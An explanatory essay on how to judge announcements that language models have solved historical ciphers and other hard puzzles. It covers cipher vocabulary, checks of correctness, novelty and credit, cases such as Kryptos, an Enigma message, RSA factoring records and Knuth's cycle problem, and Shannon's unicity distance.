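# How to judge a claim that a language model has solved a hard puzzle

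## What an announcement of a solved puzzle claims

A cipher is a method of writing a message so that only people who hold a secret can read it. Diplomats, soldiers and private letter-writers have used ciphers for centuries, and many of the secrets were lost when the people who held them died. In *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology* (2025), the historian Benedek Láng cites an estimate that enciphered texts make up about one percent of the handwritten sources in archives. The original recipient often wrote the solution above the signs, but hundreds of other texts have no accepted reading. A small community of scholars and hobbyists works on them.

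In 2026 people with little or no training in codebreaking began to solve historical ciphers with language models, the general-purpose AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. According to *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an October AFP report in The Straits Times, the latest models had produced dozens of new solutions. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, told AFP that most of the list had been solved with AI since mid-September, and called the year a turning point for historical codebreaking. One new solver, an engineer who deciphered an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, said he had needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period.

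Most of these announcements are informal. The writer prinz (2026) published *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* in a personal newsletter, and Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, used its own blog. Such posts are not refereed, and wrong solutions are common. Láng writes that cipher scholars regularly receive solutions that are plainly false or too complex to verify. Language models have increased the number of bad solutions. The sculptor Jim Sanborn, whose work *Kryptos* at CIA headquarters carries four enciphered passages, received tens of thousands of proposed solutions to the last one, many of them meaningless AI output, and began charging $50 to look at each, according to Tomokiyo's blog Cryptiana (2026). Experts can also repeat doubtful claims. In *Another Historic Cipher Falls to AI*, on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier passed on the news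 that Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, had solved a 370-year-old cipher in forty-four minutes. On 14 September he added a note saying he was no longer sure that the result was correct.

### The vocabulary of ciphers

Suppose a smuggler wants to send the message BOAT AT TEN and moves every letter three places forward in the alphabet. B becomes E, O becomes R, and the message goes out as ERDW DW WHQ. The readable message is the plaintext, and the enciphered message is the ciphertext. The key is the secret setting used to turn one into the other, here the number 3. The deciphering rule is the full procedure, key included, that anyone can follow to recover the plaintext. Here, the rule is to move each letter three places back, going from A round to Z where necessary.

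A customs officer who intercepts the note does not have the key but may guess that smugglers write about boats. A word guessed this way is called a crib. The officer writes BOAT under the first four letters and counts the places from B to E, O to R, A to D, and T to W. The count is three each time. Undoing the same shift in the other five letters, which the officer had not guessed, gives AT TEN.

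The smuggler used a substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another letter or sign. The simplest version shifts the alphabet. A better one scrambles it, so the key is a table of 26 pairs, and still better ones change the table during the message. Enigma, the machine that German forces used in the Second World War, changed the table with every letter typed, and its key was the arrangement of its wheels, rings and plugs.

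A transposition cipher keeps the letters of a message but changes their order. The smuggler's message, written in rows of three letters, is BOA, TAT, TEN. Reading down the columns turns it into BTTOAEATN, and the key is the width of the rows. Counting the letters reveals this method. According to Scientific American, codebreakers suspected a transposition in the third *Kryptos* passage because its letters occurred about as often as they do in ordinary English.

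In a book cipher, numbers refer to words or letters in a text that the sender and recipient both have. If the text is the American Declaration of Independence, which begins "When in the Course of human events, it becomes necessary", then 3 7 10 stands for the first letters of the third, seventh and tenth words, which spell TEN. The key is the exact edition of the book, because an extra or missing word changes the numbering of every word after it.

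### Four claims in one post

Here is an invented announcement of a familiar type. "Our model has solved the Harwich letter of 1781, which nobody has been able to read for 245 years. It worked for five hours without any help from us. AI can now break historical ciphers." The post contains four claims:

1. The answer is correct. The plaintext is what the writer of the letter enciphered.
2. The answer is new. Nobody had it before.
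3. The model found it. Neither a person nor a web page supplied the answer.
4. The model can do this kind of thing in general. Given other letters of the same sort, it would read a good share of them.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. For example, the reading of the Harwich letter may be right, but a local historian may have already published it in a county journal in 1931. Something similar happened with the first three passages of *Kryptos*. In 1999 the computer scientist Jim Gillogly announced a solution he had found with a computer. According to Scientific American, his announcement prompted the CIA to disclose that David Stein, one of its analysts, had already solved them by hand in 1998.

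A solution can also be only partly new. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports on a trial in which research mathematicians set problems for AI systems and independent referees checked the answers. Three systems solved the second problem, all by translating a proof that the problem's author had already published for an analogous case. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes such solutions as close enough to the earlier proof, sometimes line by line in terminology and notation, for a human reviewer to have flagged plagiarism. The statement was new and the proof was correct, but the idea came from the earlier proof. Similarly, the plaintext of an enciphered letter may be unknown even though its key has already been published with a different letter.

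Even if the Harwich reading is right and nobody had it before, the model may not have found it. Perhaps the user, after three hours of failure, suggested trying the motto of the sender's regiment as the key, and the model did the rest. The post's "without any help from us" would then be false about the one step that mattered, finding the key.

"The model found it" combines several claims, because somebody also has to choose the puzzle, suggest an approach and check the result. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted work in information theory, found that human researchers had formulated or selected the main question in every case it covered. The survey recommends stating how the solution was reached and how it was then verified, instead of giving the whole work one label. The work that Vals AI announced is an in-between case. The user let the model choose the cipher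 but told it to avoid ciphers that had already been solved or could support many plausible answers, and encouraged it to read about the model's best results in mathematics first.

A claim is harder to judge when the model found the key on a web page than when a user supplied it. Human solvers also rely on such finds, and nobody thinks less of their results. *Cryptiana* reports that a paragraph in a 1574 letter from the French ambassador to Denmark may have been too short to solve by analysis. Sergey Ryabov read it after finding another of the ambassador's letters, from 1578, with the decipherment in the margin. His solution was correct and new, and he deserves credit for it, but it is evidence of skill in searching archives rather than in breaking ciphers. A model's solution that relies on a key found online is likewise evidence of skill in searching.

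Finally, the model may have found the answer alone and still lack the general ability. For example, the user may have tried it on forty letters, got nonsense for thirty-nine, and posted only about the one it solved.

The third claim can be true even when the second is false. Gillogly was not the first to read *Kryptos*, but he did work the passages out. For a language model, though, a false second claim casts doubt on the third, because a text printed in 1931 may have been in the model's training data. The model may then have recalled the answer instead of working it out.

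### Two meanings of "mechanism"

Readers of an announcement often ask for the mechanism behind the solution, which can mean two things. It can mean the deciphering rule, which is the same whoever finds it and which anyone can test by applying it to the ciphertext. It can also mean an account, given by the model or its user, of how the model found the rule. The evidence for that account is the run record, meaning the saved prompts, model output, web searches, programs and failed attempts.

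An Enigma message from July 1941 shows that an answer can be checked separately from the claim about how it was found. The message had resisted all attempts since 2005 when, in September 2026, a user of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sent a proposed key and plaintext to Frode Weierud, who publishes unbroken Enigma messages online. Weierud (2026) writes in *The MVUEH Break* that it was immediately clear that both were correct. He needed only the deciphering rule to judge them.

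The account of the run was less complete. The model's logs contained references to two files in the German federal archives. The references were right, but Weierud's website does not list them, and he could not tell where the model had found them. In a comment under the post by Schneier (2026), *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, he explained that only the user had all the logs. He also doubted that the files had mattered to the break. Weierud writes that the model did the work "entirely on its own". He may well be right, but he based that statement on only some of the logs, whereas the key can be checked without them.

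Someone can also have the plaintext without the deciphering rule. In 2025 two writers found the text of the fourth *Kryptos* passage among Sanborn's papers at the Smithsonian Institution. They had the right 97 letters but not the method that connects them to the letters on the sculpture, and Scientific American notes that anyone who claims a solution must show how they decoded it. Sanborn went ahead with a planned auction of the secret because the encryption scheme had not come out, and a buyer paid $963,000 for it and the rest of the archive.

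### Is a correct result enough?

People who argue over these announcements tend to hold one of two positions. The first is that a correct result is proof enough, however the solver reached it. The mathematician Timothy Chow said in an online discussion of machine-generated proofs, recorded in Meiburg and Chow (2025), that once an argument has been properly vetted, its origin does not matter.

This position is strong for many ciphers. Láng points out that when a solver publishes the key to a simple substitution cipher, anyone can test it on a different part of the text without trusting the solver or knowing the solver's methods. The historian Benjamin Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, says that a problem suits current models partly because somebody can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution. Fairness is another argument for this position, since human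 codebreakers follow hunches and get lucky, and their colleagues accept the key without requiring a record of how they found it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "anthropocentric bias" for, among other things, holding models to standards that people would not meet either.

The second position is that a result shows little about the solver if the method can't be inspected. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single accuracy figure on a test mixes language understanding, memorisation (giving an answer stored in training), use of shortcuts, and reasoning. If a score over many questions can't separate these, one solved cipher can't either.

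The two positions are compatible because they are about different claims. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) states the relevant rule from the theory of evidence: an observation strongly supports a hypothesis when it was probable under that hypothesis and improbable under the competing ones. If a simple key turns all of a long ciphertext into fluent, fitting prose, the result is excellent evidence for the first claim, because it is expected if the key is right and very unlikely if the key is wrong.

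For the third claim, the competing hypotheses are instead that the model worked out the key or that it found the answer on a web page. A correct plaintext is consistent with both. As an invented example, suppose that a reader starts by thinking the two equally likely, and that a model would succeed three times in ten when working from scratch and every time with the answer in front of it. After a correct plaintext appears, the odds are 0.3 to 1, and the probability that the model worked out the key has dropped from 50 percent to about 23 percent. The drop would be larger for a harder puzzle. Even odds are too pessimistic for a letter whose solution specialists have long sought without success. But whatever the starting odds, the first explanation can gain support only from evidence that would differ between the two, such as a thorough search for earlier publication or a record of what the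 model looked up and which programs it ran.

The first position therefore fits the first claim, at least where there is a definite rule that others can apply, and the second position fits the third and fourth claims. Neither settles the second claim, about whether anyone had the answer before. A reader can look into that by searching libraries, archives and websites, without knowing anything about the run.

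The second position also has a limit. *Agentic Large Language Models* borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, which is what shows on one occasion under particular conditions. A single success or failure therefore does not settle whether a model has a capacity. In February 2026 Tomokiyo described a puzzle from a Japanese television series, a 36-digit number that hides a word. Its prime factorisation is 2⁵ × 3¹⁴ × 5⁹ × 7⁷ × 11¹³ × 13¹, and the exponents, read as positions in the alphabet, spell ENIGMA. He found it interesting that AI had failed at something so simple. That failure did not show that language models could not break ciphers, and by the autumn at least one had done so.

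## Which answers can be checked without knowing how they were found

How easily a reader can check an answer without knowing how it was found depends on the kind of puzzle. Anyone can confirm some answers with a single multiplication. To judge a proposed reading of a manuscript in an invented language, a reader must first learn the proposed vocabulary. Most ciphers fall somewhere between these two in difficulty of checking.

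### Prime factors

A prime is a whole number, such as 7 or 13, whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but finding them from their product is very hard, and the RSA encryption scheme relies on this difference. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products, kept the factors secret, and offered cash prizes for finding them. The contest ended long ago, but people still work on the list.

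On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X, followed by the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 is a 260-digit (862-bit) number from the RSA challenge list. Until then, the largest number on the list that anyone had publicly factored was RSA-250, in 2020. Anyone could confirm Lu's claim by dividing RSA-260 by his number, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explained.

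At that point almost nobody knew how Lu had done it. He said he had used "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American doubted this, reported that he had seemingly used no AI, and presumed that he had tried primes at random until one divided evenly, which can't be right because there are about 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits. Lu published a technical description on 9 September. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, by kjfriedo on the Czech technology site Root.cz, summarises it. Lu had used a known algorithm, the general number field sieve, in open-source software adapted to run on graphics processors (GPUs). Cognition's Devin AI coding agents had helped write and optimise the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the computation.

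The algorithm looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the target. If the target is 91, then 10 and 3 work, because their squares, 100 and 9, both leave a remainder of 9. The difference between the squares is 91, which equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), so the factors are 7 and 13. For a 260-digit target, nobody can guess such a pair. Lu's programs collected 8.3 billion distinct relations between numbers and combined them with a matrix of about 656 million rows. According to kjfriedo, the work took about 4,900 GPU-days, at an estimated cost of $414,000.

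A person can check the answer without knowing how it was found. The 130 digits were correct throughout the six days in which the public explanation changed from paper and pencil to a wrong guess, and then to a detailed technical description.

Sixteen days after Lu's post, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit number RSA-896. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Weis (2026) prints the number and both factors in *RSA-896*, so a reader can start checking by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489. Since 919 × 489 = 449,391, the product of the factors must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. A computer can multiply the full factors in well under a second.

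Multiplying the primes to get RSA-896 establishes that the answer is correct. It doesn't show who or what found them, because the result would be the same if somebody who had kept the primes since 1991 had leaked them. It also provides little evidence of general ability. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the record, estimates that a 2048-bit number, the size it treats as today's standard, would be about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 with the same algorithm.

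### Claude's cycles

Other answers are easy to test in any single case but are supposed to hold in infinitely many. In February 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found such an answer to a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on for several weeks. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes the discovery.

The puzzle can be pictured as a building with m floors, each a grid of m by m rooms. Every room has three one-way doors, one for each direction: along, across and up. The last room in any direction leads back to the first. Knuth wanted three round trips that each visit every room exactly once and that together use every door exactly once. He had solved the case m = 3, which has 27 rooms and 81 doors, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by experiment for each m from 4 to 16. They lacked a general rule for every m above 2.

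Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's exact wording and told it to update a progress file after every program it ran, which let Knuth describe the search in detail. Claude tried simple formulas, which failed, and a brute-force search, which was too slow. At attempt 15 it sorted the rooms into layers. A room's layer s is the remainder when the sum of its three coordinates, i + j + k, each numbered from 0, is divided by m, and every door leads from one layer to the next. Computer searches then found solutions for m = 3 and m = 4 but no general pattern, and after attempt 25 Claude wrote "Need pure math." At attempt 30 it went back to an earlier solution and noticed that the choice of doors in each layer depended on only one coordinate. At attempt 31, about an hour into the session, it turned this observation into a short program.

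The rule for the first of the three trips is compact:

- When s = 0, raise i if j = m − 1, and otherwise raise k.
- When s lies between 0 and m − 1, raise k if i = m − 1, and otherwise raise j.
- When s = m − 1, raise j if i is above 0, and otherwise raise k.

Raising a coordinate means adding 1, except that m − 1 goes back to 0. When m = 3, the trip can start in room 022. There s is 1 and i is 0, so j rises from 2 to 0 and the next room is 002. In that room s is 2 and i is 0, so k rises from 2 to 0 and the next room is 000. After 27 steps the trip has visited every room and is back at 022.

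Claude's program produced valid trips for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers then ran it for every odd m from 3 to 101, and it worked each time. The test is conclusive for each of those values because the computer can follow the trips and check whether they miss a room or repeat a door. But testing 50 values doesn't prove the claim, which was about all odd numbers.

Knuth's figures show how a rule can pass the first few tests and then fail. For m = 3 there are 11,502 round trips through all the rooms. Knuth defined a standard way of extending each of them to larger odd values of m. Only 1,012 work at m = 5, and 16 of those fail at m = 7. The other 996 work for every odd m, which he knew only because he had a proof.

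The proof for Claude's rule is also Knuth's. In the first trip, i changes only when s = 0 and j = m − 1, so the trip finishes with the rooms that have one value of i before it moves to the next. Among the rooms with i = 0, k goes up by 2 between visits to layer 0. With m = 5, k takes all five values on those visits, in the order 3, 0, 2, 4, 1. With m = 4, it would take only 3 and 1, and the trip would move on with half the rooms unvisited. The proof therefore establishes the odd case and explains why the rule fails for even numbers, which testing on odd numbers could not have done.

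Claude found the construction, while people chose the problem, coached the model, ran the wider test and proved the result. Stappers had to restart the session several times after errors, losing some earlier search results, and repeatedly remind Claude to document its progress. When he asked it to continue with even values of m, it got stuck. It had found solutions for 4, 6 and 8 but no general rule, and eventually it could no longer write and run its own test programs correctly.

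Others soon settled the even case. In March, Park (2026) proved in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus* that solutions exist for every m from 3 upwards, and formalised the construction in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a paper on a system of many AI agents for mathematical research, mentions an even-case construction by GPT-5.3-Codex that was proved later with the help of GPT-5.4 Pro. It also describes a simpler construction, from a multi-agent search, that a computer had confirmed up to m = 2,000 but that still lacked a general proof. Such constructions can be tested without knowing how an AI system found them, but a reader should ask which values the test covered and whether anyone has proved the rest.

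### Kryptos K4: a plaintext without its rule

With a cipher, the solver has to supply both the plaintext and the deciphering rule. For example, Sanborn enciphered the first two passages of his sculpture *Kryptos* with the Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter by an amount taken from a keyword. With the keyword SPY, the first letter moves 19 places because S is the nineteenth letter of the alphabet, the second moves 16, the third 25, and then the sequence repeats. According to Scientific American's *How the World's Most Famous Code Was Cracked*, Sanborn's keywords were PALIMPSEST and ABSCISSA, and he used a rearranged alphabet, beginning KRYPTOS, that he had cut into the sculpture.

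The second passage has 372 characters and its keyword, ABSCISSA, has eight letters, so each letter sets the shift for 46 or 47 characters. One wrong letter in the keyword would turn about an eighth of the text to nonsense. Separate solvers also reached the same result. A small team at the National Security Agency read the first three passages in 1992, before Gillogly or the CIA's David Stein, though the agency disclosed this only after Gillogly's announcement.

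The fourth passage, K4, begins OBKR and went unsolved for 35 years. The announcement of Sanborn's auction mentioned "coding charts" held at the Smithsonian. The journalists Jarett Kobek and Richard Byrne then found the plaintext there and emailed it to Sanborn on 3 September 2025. They refused his request to sign nondisclosure agreements but agreed to keep the text secret. When Scientific American reported this several months later, the public knew neither the text nor the method.

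The article treats this as something other than deciphering and compares it to finding a password on a sticky note. There is a good technical reason for the distinction: a solver who may choose a separate shift for every letter can make the ciphertext fit any message of the same length. OBKR can stand for BOAT, with shifts of 13, 13, 10 and 24, or for GOLD, with shifts of 8, 13, 25 and 14. Any text of 97 letters fits K4 in this way, so a solver who sends in a fluent message with a list of 97 shifts has shown nothing. A convincing solution needs a rule that is much shorter than the message and that a stranger can apply to the letters on the sculpture.

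The text that Kobek and Byrne found is credible instead because it came from the sculptor's own papers. This is ordinary historical evidence, the kind used to authenticate a signed letter or a will. A language model's plaintext has no such origin, so its credibility depends on the rule that links it to the ciphertext.

The find also means that somebody who has the plaintext can use all of it as a crib to look for a method that turns it into the ciphertext. Working out Sanborn's method that way would be a real contribution, but it would be easier than reading K4 from the sculpture alone. Even a correct method for K4 would therefore not show whether the solver had seen the text first.

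### Láng's order of ciphers

Láng proposes classifying ciphers by how well other people can confirm or refute a solution, whereas most classifications go by how the cipher works. He mostly speaks of confirmation rather than proof, because later evidence can overturn a reading that once looked secure.

Solutions to simple substitution ciphers are the easiest to confirm, and solutions to ciphers that change alphabet during the message, like the Vigenère, are as easy once somebody has the key. Tired scribes repeated and dropped letters, which can break a codebreaker's assumption that no word contains the same letter three times running. Some scribes used one sign for both u and v, or ignored accents, so a solver has to decide which habits the writer had. Láng says that arbitrary choices inevitably enter the work this way. These choices rarely cause lasting disputes, because a wrong alphabet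 soon fails on the rest of the text.

Homophonic ciphers give the most common letters several signs each, so that no sign stands out by its frequency. Their users often added signs for syllables and whole words, and signs that meant nothing. A reader can usually confirm the letters as in a simple substitution cipher, though a short text with many different signs, like the Zodiac killer's 340-character cipher, may also need a calculation. Signs for whole words are harder to confirm. Suppose a solver reads sign 212 as "Spain" because that suits one sentence. If the sign occurs in six other places and "Spain" makes sense in all of them, each one supports the reading. If the sign occurs only once, "France" may fit equally well.

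Láng compares this to the hermeneutic circle, in which a reader understands the parts of a text through the whole and the whole through its parts. Even a good solution often leaves one or two signs unread, and admitting such gaps does not weaken an announcement. It is more suspicious to assign a meaning confidently to a sign that appears only once.

A proper solution to a transposition cipher puts every letter of the message back in its place, as with the 337 characters of the third *Kryptos* passage, and anyone can repeat it. But a solver who uses only some of the letters can find words that nobody hid, such as NAZI in every third letter of GENERALIZATION.

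The best-known claims of this sort concern the Bible. In 1994 the Israeli mathematician Eliyahu Rips and two colleagues reported that letters at equal intervals in the Hebrew text of Genesis spelled the names of rabbis who lived long after it was written. The American journalist Michael Drosnin used the idea to make prophecies in a bestselling book, and said he had used the method to predict the assassination of Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli prime minister.

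Such words can turn up by chance. A text of a million letters contains about 100 billion sets of six letters at equal intervals, reading forwards. If all 26 letters are equally common, six random letters spell a given word about once in 309 million tries, so that word should appear around 320 times. A searcher who also accepts any of several names, in either direction, and any suggestive word nearby will almost certainly find a match.

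Drosnin said he would take the criticism seriously if someone found assassinations in *Moby Dick*. The mathematician Brendan McKay and his colleagues found those of Indira Gandhi, Leon Trotsky, Abraham Lincoln and John F. Kennedy, among others, with the word "hammer" near Trotsky's name. They also found a "prediction" of a terrorist attack in Bali in one of Drosnin's own books. A reader can test any solution that uses only part of a text in the same way, by applying the method to a text that certainly has no hidden message and checking whether one appears there too.

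### The Beale papers

A published solution to a book cipher may look perfect and still raise doubts about where it came from. The Beale papers are the standard example. They include three messages in numbers about a treasure that a man named Beale supposedly hid in Bedford County, Virginia, in the 1820s. According to the story, James B. Ward solved the second message with the Declaration of Independence as the key. His plaintext gives the quantity of gold, and according to it, the first message describes the hiding place and the third names the heirs.

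When several cryptologists repeated this procedure, they got something far from the clear message that Ward had published, even though the solution looks strong, with a famous text as the key and fluent English as the result. The results differed partly because copies of the Declaration varied in small ways, such as whether an expression counted as one word or two, which changed the numbering. The encipherer had also made many mistakes in counting the words.

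To arrive at the published text, Ward must have used the exact version of the Declaration that Beale had used some sixty years earlier, and made the same counting errors. He mentioned none of this and presented the work as straightforward. Láng asks whether it was straightforward because Ward had written the cipher himself. A patient solver could also have reached the text innocently, by correcting the numbering little by little until the sentences made sense. But that solver would have had a long list of corrections to report, and Ward reported none.

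The plaintext of the second message is right, but the account of how it was found still matters. Ward describes a smooth solution, and others who tried his method did not find it so smooth. That discrepancy is the main reason to question who wrote the message and whether there was ever any gold.

Other details in the papers support the same conclusion. The writer numbered the messages as though he knew that somebody would solve the second one first. The third message is supposed to identify thirty treasure hunters and their families, but it has only 618 characters. Sixty names would take up all of them at about ten letters each, leaving no room for the addresses.

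Nobody has found the book needed to decipher the first or third message, though many people have announced solutions. Deciphered with the Declaration, the first message is nonsense except for one stretch where the letters run in alphabetical order from A to P. Some think a hoaxer had grown tired of inventing random numbers, while others see a deliberate hint at a second layer of encipherment. William Friedman, who broke many wartime ciphers, was undecided about whether the papers were a hoax. Most recent statistical studies point to a hoax, but according to Láng no one can prove that a series of numbers has no solution. New readings of the first message can therefore keep appearing, and a model could easily produce one. A reading is worth checking only if it names the exact edition it uses and lists every correction to the numbering.

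### The Rohonc Codex

Láng places artificial languages last. In these, a sign stands for a word or an idea, and the author may have invented the grammar. He imagines a solver who declares that a manuscript is a list of nouns with no grammar. Nobody could refute this, because any series of signs can be read as a series of nouns. One solver could turn the manuscript into a list of demons and another into a list of alchemical terms, and both keys would fit perfectly. He considers pairing words with signs dangerous because it works too easily. A skilled solver can get a passable prayer out of almost anything, and a language model can write such prayers much faster than a person.

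Many people had tried and failed to read the Rohonc Codex, an illustrated manuscript, as Old Hungarian, vulgar Latin, ancient Romanian, Sanskrit or another language. One early proposal treated its characters as simple letters, and other researchers soon refuted it. Two Hungarian researchers, Gábor Tokai and Levente Király, used repeated passages to work out the correct order of the loose pages. The pictures showed biblical scenes, and the two researchers identified the names of the four evangelists in patterns that recurred at the start of chapters. They used Bible stories to identify the digits, then assigned meanings to the remaining groups of signs by trial and error. They concluded that the codex is a religious work, with gospel stories and prayers, written in an invented system of signs for words.

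The solvers knew how easily the method could go wrong. Their rule was that each symbol should have one meaning and that every exception needed evidence. Some exceptions remain. One group of signs can mean "we", "man" or "you", and another "I am" or "you are". With enough freedom of this kind, a solver could read the Gospels into any page.

A reader who wants to judge the solution has to learn the vocabulary, accept the odd grammar for now, and see whether the text then makes sense. Láng thinks it does. Words from one part of the codex make other parts readable. The Lord's Prayer and the parable of the good and bad fruit from the Gospel of Matthew both appear, as do the right numbers, including five loaves and two fish, twelve baskets and ten thousand talents. Tokai and Király have also put their dictionary online, so anyone can look up a word and find every place it occurs.

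The numbers are weaker evidence than they first appear, because Tokai and Király used Bible stories to identify the digits. A story that helped to fix the sign for five can't also confirm it, so only numbers in other stories can. The long quotations are better evidence, because every word of a whole prayer has to match signs that keep the same meanings elsewhere in the codex.

The first publication, in 2018, had a mixed reception, and Láng does not expect quick or complete confirmation for any text of this type. He regards a reading that accounts for 98 percent of the signs as sufficient. A newcomer can test the dictionary, whether it comes from two scholars or a language model, by trying to read pages that were not used to build it.

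## Calculating whether a wrong key could give a readable text

Messages about assassinations can be found in *Moby Dick* because a long book contains so many sets of letters that some of them spell something. Similarly, if an encrypted message is short and a solver has enough keys to choose from, some wrong key will turn it into English. For many ciphers, a reader can calculate how likely this is with a method that the American mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1949. Shapiro (2026) explains in *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims* how to apply it to historical ciphers. He wants cryptologists to do this routinely, partly out of fairness, because anyone can check a calculation, whereas people may see an expert's objection that their rules are too loose as a matter of opinion.

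### The unicity distance

If a computer tries every possible key on a ciphertext, the wrong keys will mostly produce gibberish, but a few may produce readable text. Such a text is called a spurious solution. The expected number of spurious solutions depends on how many keys there are and how rare readable text is among all strings of letters.

Both quantities can be measured in bits. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among eight is three bits (2³ = 8). The key entropy, written H(K), is the number of bits in the choice of a key. When all keys are equally likely, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of keys. In a simple substitution cipher, A can become any of 26 letters, B any of the remaining 25, and so on. That makes 26 × 25 × … × 1 keys, written 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶. The key entropy is therefore log₂ 26!, or 88.4 bits.

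The other quantity is the redundancy of the language, R. A letter picked at random from 26 carries log₂ 26 = 4.70 bits. A letter in an English sentence carries much less, because a reader can often predict it. Shannon had people guess the letters of a text and estimated from the results that each letter carries 0.6 to 1.3 bits. Shapiro uses 1.17 bits, a quarter of the maximum, which makes R 3.53 bits per letter.

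With n letters there are 2^(4.70n) possible strings, and about 2^(1.17n) of them are sensible English. One string in 2^(3.53n) is therefore readable. If wrong keys produce more or less random strings, then trying all 2^H(K) keys should give about 2^(H(K) − 3.53n) readable results. This number falls to one when 3.53n equals H(K). The length at which that happens is the unicity distance, U:

U = H(K) / R

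For a simple substitution cipher, U is 88.4 / 3.53, or about 25 letters. There are about 2.4 × 10³⁵ strings of that length, and by this estimate about 700 million of them are English. A random string therefore has about one chance in 3.4 × 10²⁶ of being readable. The solver has 4 × 10²⁶ keys to try, so about one wrong key should produce readable text by chance.

Each additional letter reduces the chance that a wrong key gives English by a factor of more than eleven. At 40 letters, the chance that any wrong key does so is about one in 8 quadrillion. With very short texts, many wrong keys give readable English. The ciphertext XQZ can stand for CAT, DOG, THE or any other word of three different letters, and nothing in the ciphertext shows which is right.

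A solver needs a message somewhat longer than U, because one spurious solution is likely at that length. Shapiro cites a 1977 formula by James Reeds, who added 20 bits to the key entropy as a safety margin. For simple substitution, this raises the required length to about 31 letters, at which Reeds was 99.8 percent confident that no spurious solution exists. Shapiro suggests that cryptologists might prefer a margin of 50 percent, which would require about 38 letters.

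These lengths concern whether the solution is unique, not whether anyone can find it. A codebreaker who relies only on the frequencies of three-letter groups uses 1.41 bits of redundancy per letter instead of 3.53, and needs about 63 letters. If a text has between 31 and 63 letters, a solver may therefore struggle to find a solution that others can easily confirm.

### A marginal note of eight letters

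If the key is small enough, even a very short message can pass this test. A reader of Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene*, probably in 1597, wrote YB: YRFGRE in the margin beside the line that introduces the Redcross knight. Moving each letter twelve places in the 24-letter alphabet of the time gives LO: LESTER, meaning Lord Leicester, a statesman close to Queen Elizabeth. The note interests literary scholars because it suggests that one of Spenser's contemporaries thought the knight represented a real person.

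A shift cipher with 24 settings has a key entropy of only 4.6 bits, so the formula gives a unicity distance of 1.3 letters. Shapiro does not trust an average for so short a text and counts directly instead:

- There are 24⁸, or about 110 billion, strings of eight letters.
- Perhaps 10,000 of them would make an acceptable note. This is his rough figure for the number of eight-letter words in English.
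- Any one shift therefore has about one chance in 11 million of producing an acceptable note by accident.
- With 24 shifts to try, the chance is about 1 in 458,000.

Shapiro calls the figure of 10,000 conservative, but it is a guess. LO: LESTER is an abbreviation followed by a name in a variant spelling, and anyone who accepts that would accept many other notes too. If a million strings would have been accepted, the chance of getting one by accident would be about 1 in 4,600, which is still small.

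The result depends on the rule being a shift. If any letter could stand for any other, YB: YRFGRE could equally be TO TEMPER or BY BEAVER.

### Random keys and memorable ones

The Vigenère cipher, which Sanborn used for the first two passages of *Kryptos*, repeats a series of shifts. If the series has 16 random shifts, a 16-letter message is impossible to solve, because every possible text of that length has a key that produces it. A 21-letter message uses the first five shifts twice, which gives a solver a little evidence for checking a key. The key entropy is 16 × 4.70 = 75.2 bits and the unicity distance is 21.3 letters, so a 21-letter solution is still slightly too short to pass the test.

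People seldom choose random keys, though. Shapiro imagines the message HE DISCOVERED LOGARITHMS encrypted with the key NAPIER WAS CUNNING, which also has 16 letters. If the key has to be a sensible phrase, each letter contributes only 1.17 bits of entropy. The key's total entropy drops to 18.7 bits and the unicity distance to 5.3 letters. The message has 22 letters, about four times the unicity distance, so the solution passes easily.

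Shapiro's calculation implies there are only about 426,000 sensible phrases of 16 letters. That seems low, and he concedes that the redundancy figure may be too high for short phrases, but he argues that the link between Napier and logarithms makes up for it. A solver can use the smaller key entropy only if the key is a phrase, and has to count all 75.2 bits if it is sixteen arbitrary shifts.

The same arithmetic shows why a readable text is not evidence for a key of 97 separate shifts, which could fit any text to the fourth *Kryptos* passage. The key's entropy is 97 × 4.70, or 456 bits, so the unicity distance is 129 letters, more than the passage contains. A longer message would not help, because with a free shift for every letter the unicity distance is always a third longer than the message.

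### Rules with free choices

Anything a solver is free to decide adds to the key entropy, whether or not the solver calls it a key. Shapiro gives the example of *Contramours*, a French dialogue published under a pseudonym in the late sixteenth century. The first letters of the lines in a fourteen-line poem at the front spell THOMAS SEBILLET. If the book had five such poems, and a searcher would have accepted either the first or the last letters of the lines, there were ten places to look. That choice adds only 3.3 bits of key entropy, so a 14-letter name is far too long to appear there by accident.

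If the searcher could instead take any of the first ten letters in each line, choosing separately for each line, there would be 10¹⁴ ways to pick fourteen letters, or 46.5 bits. The unicity distance would be 13 letters, and with Reeds's margin the name would need 19. The name has only fourteen, so finding it in the same poem would prove nothing.

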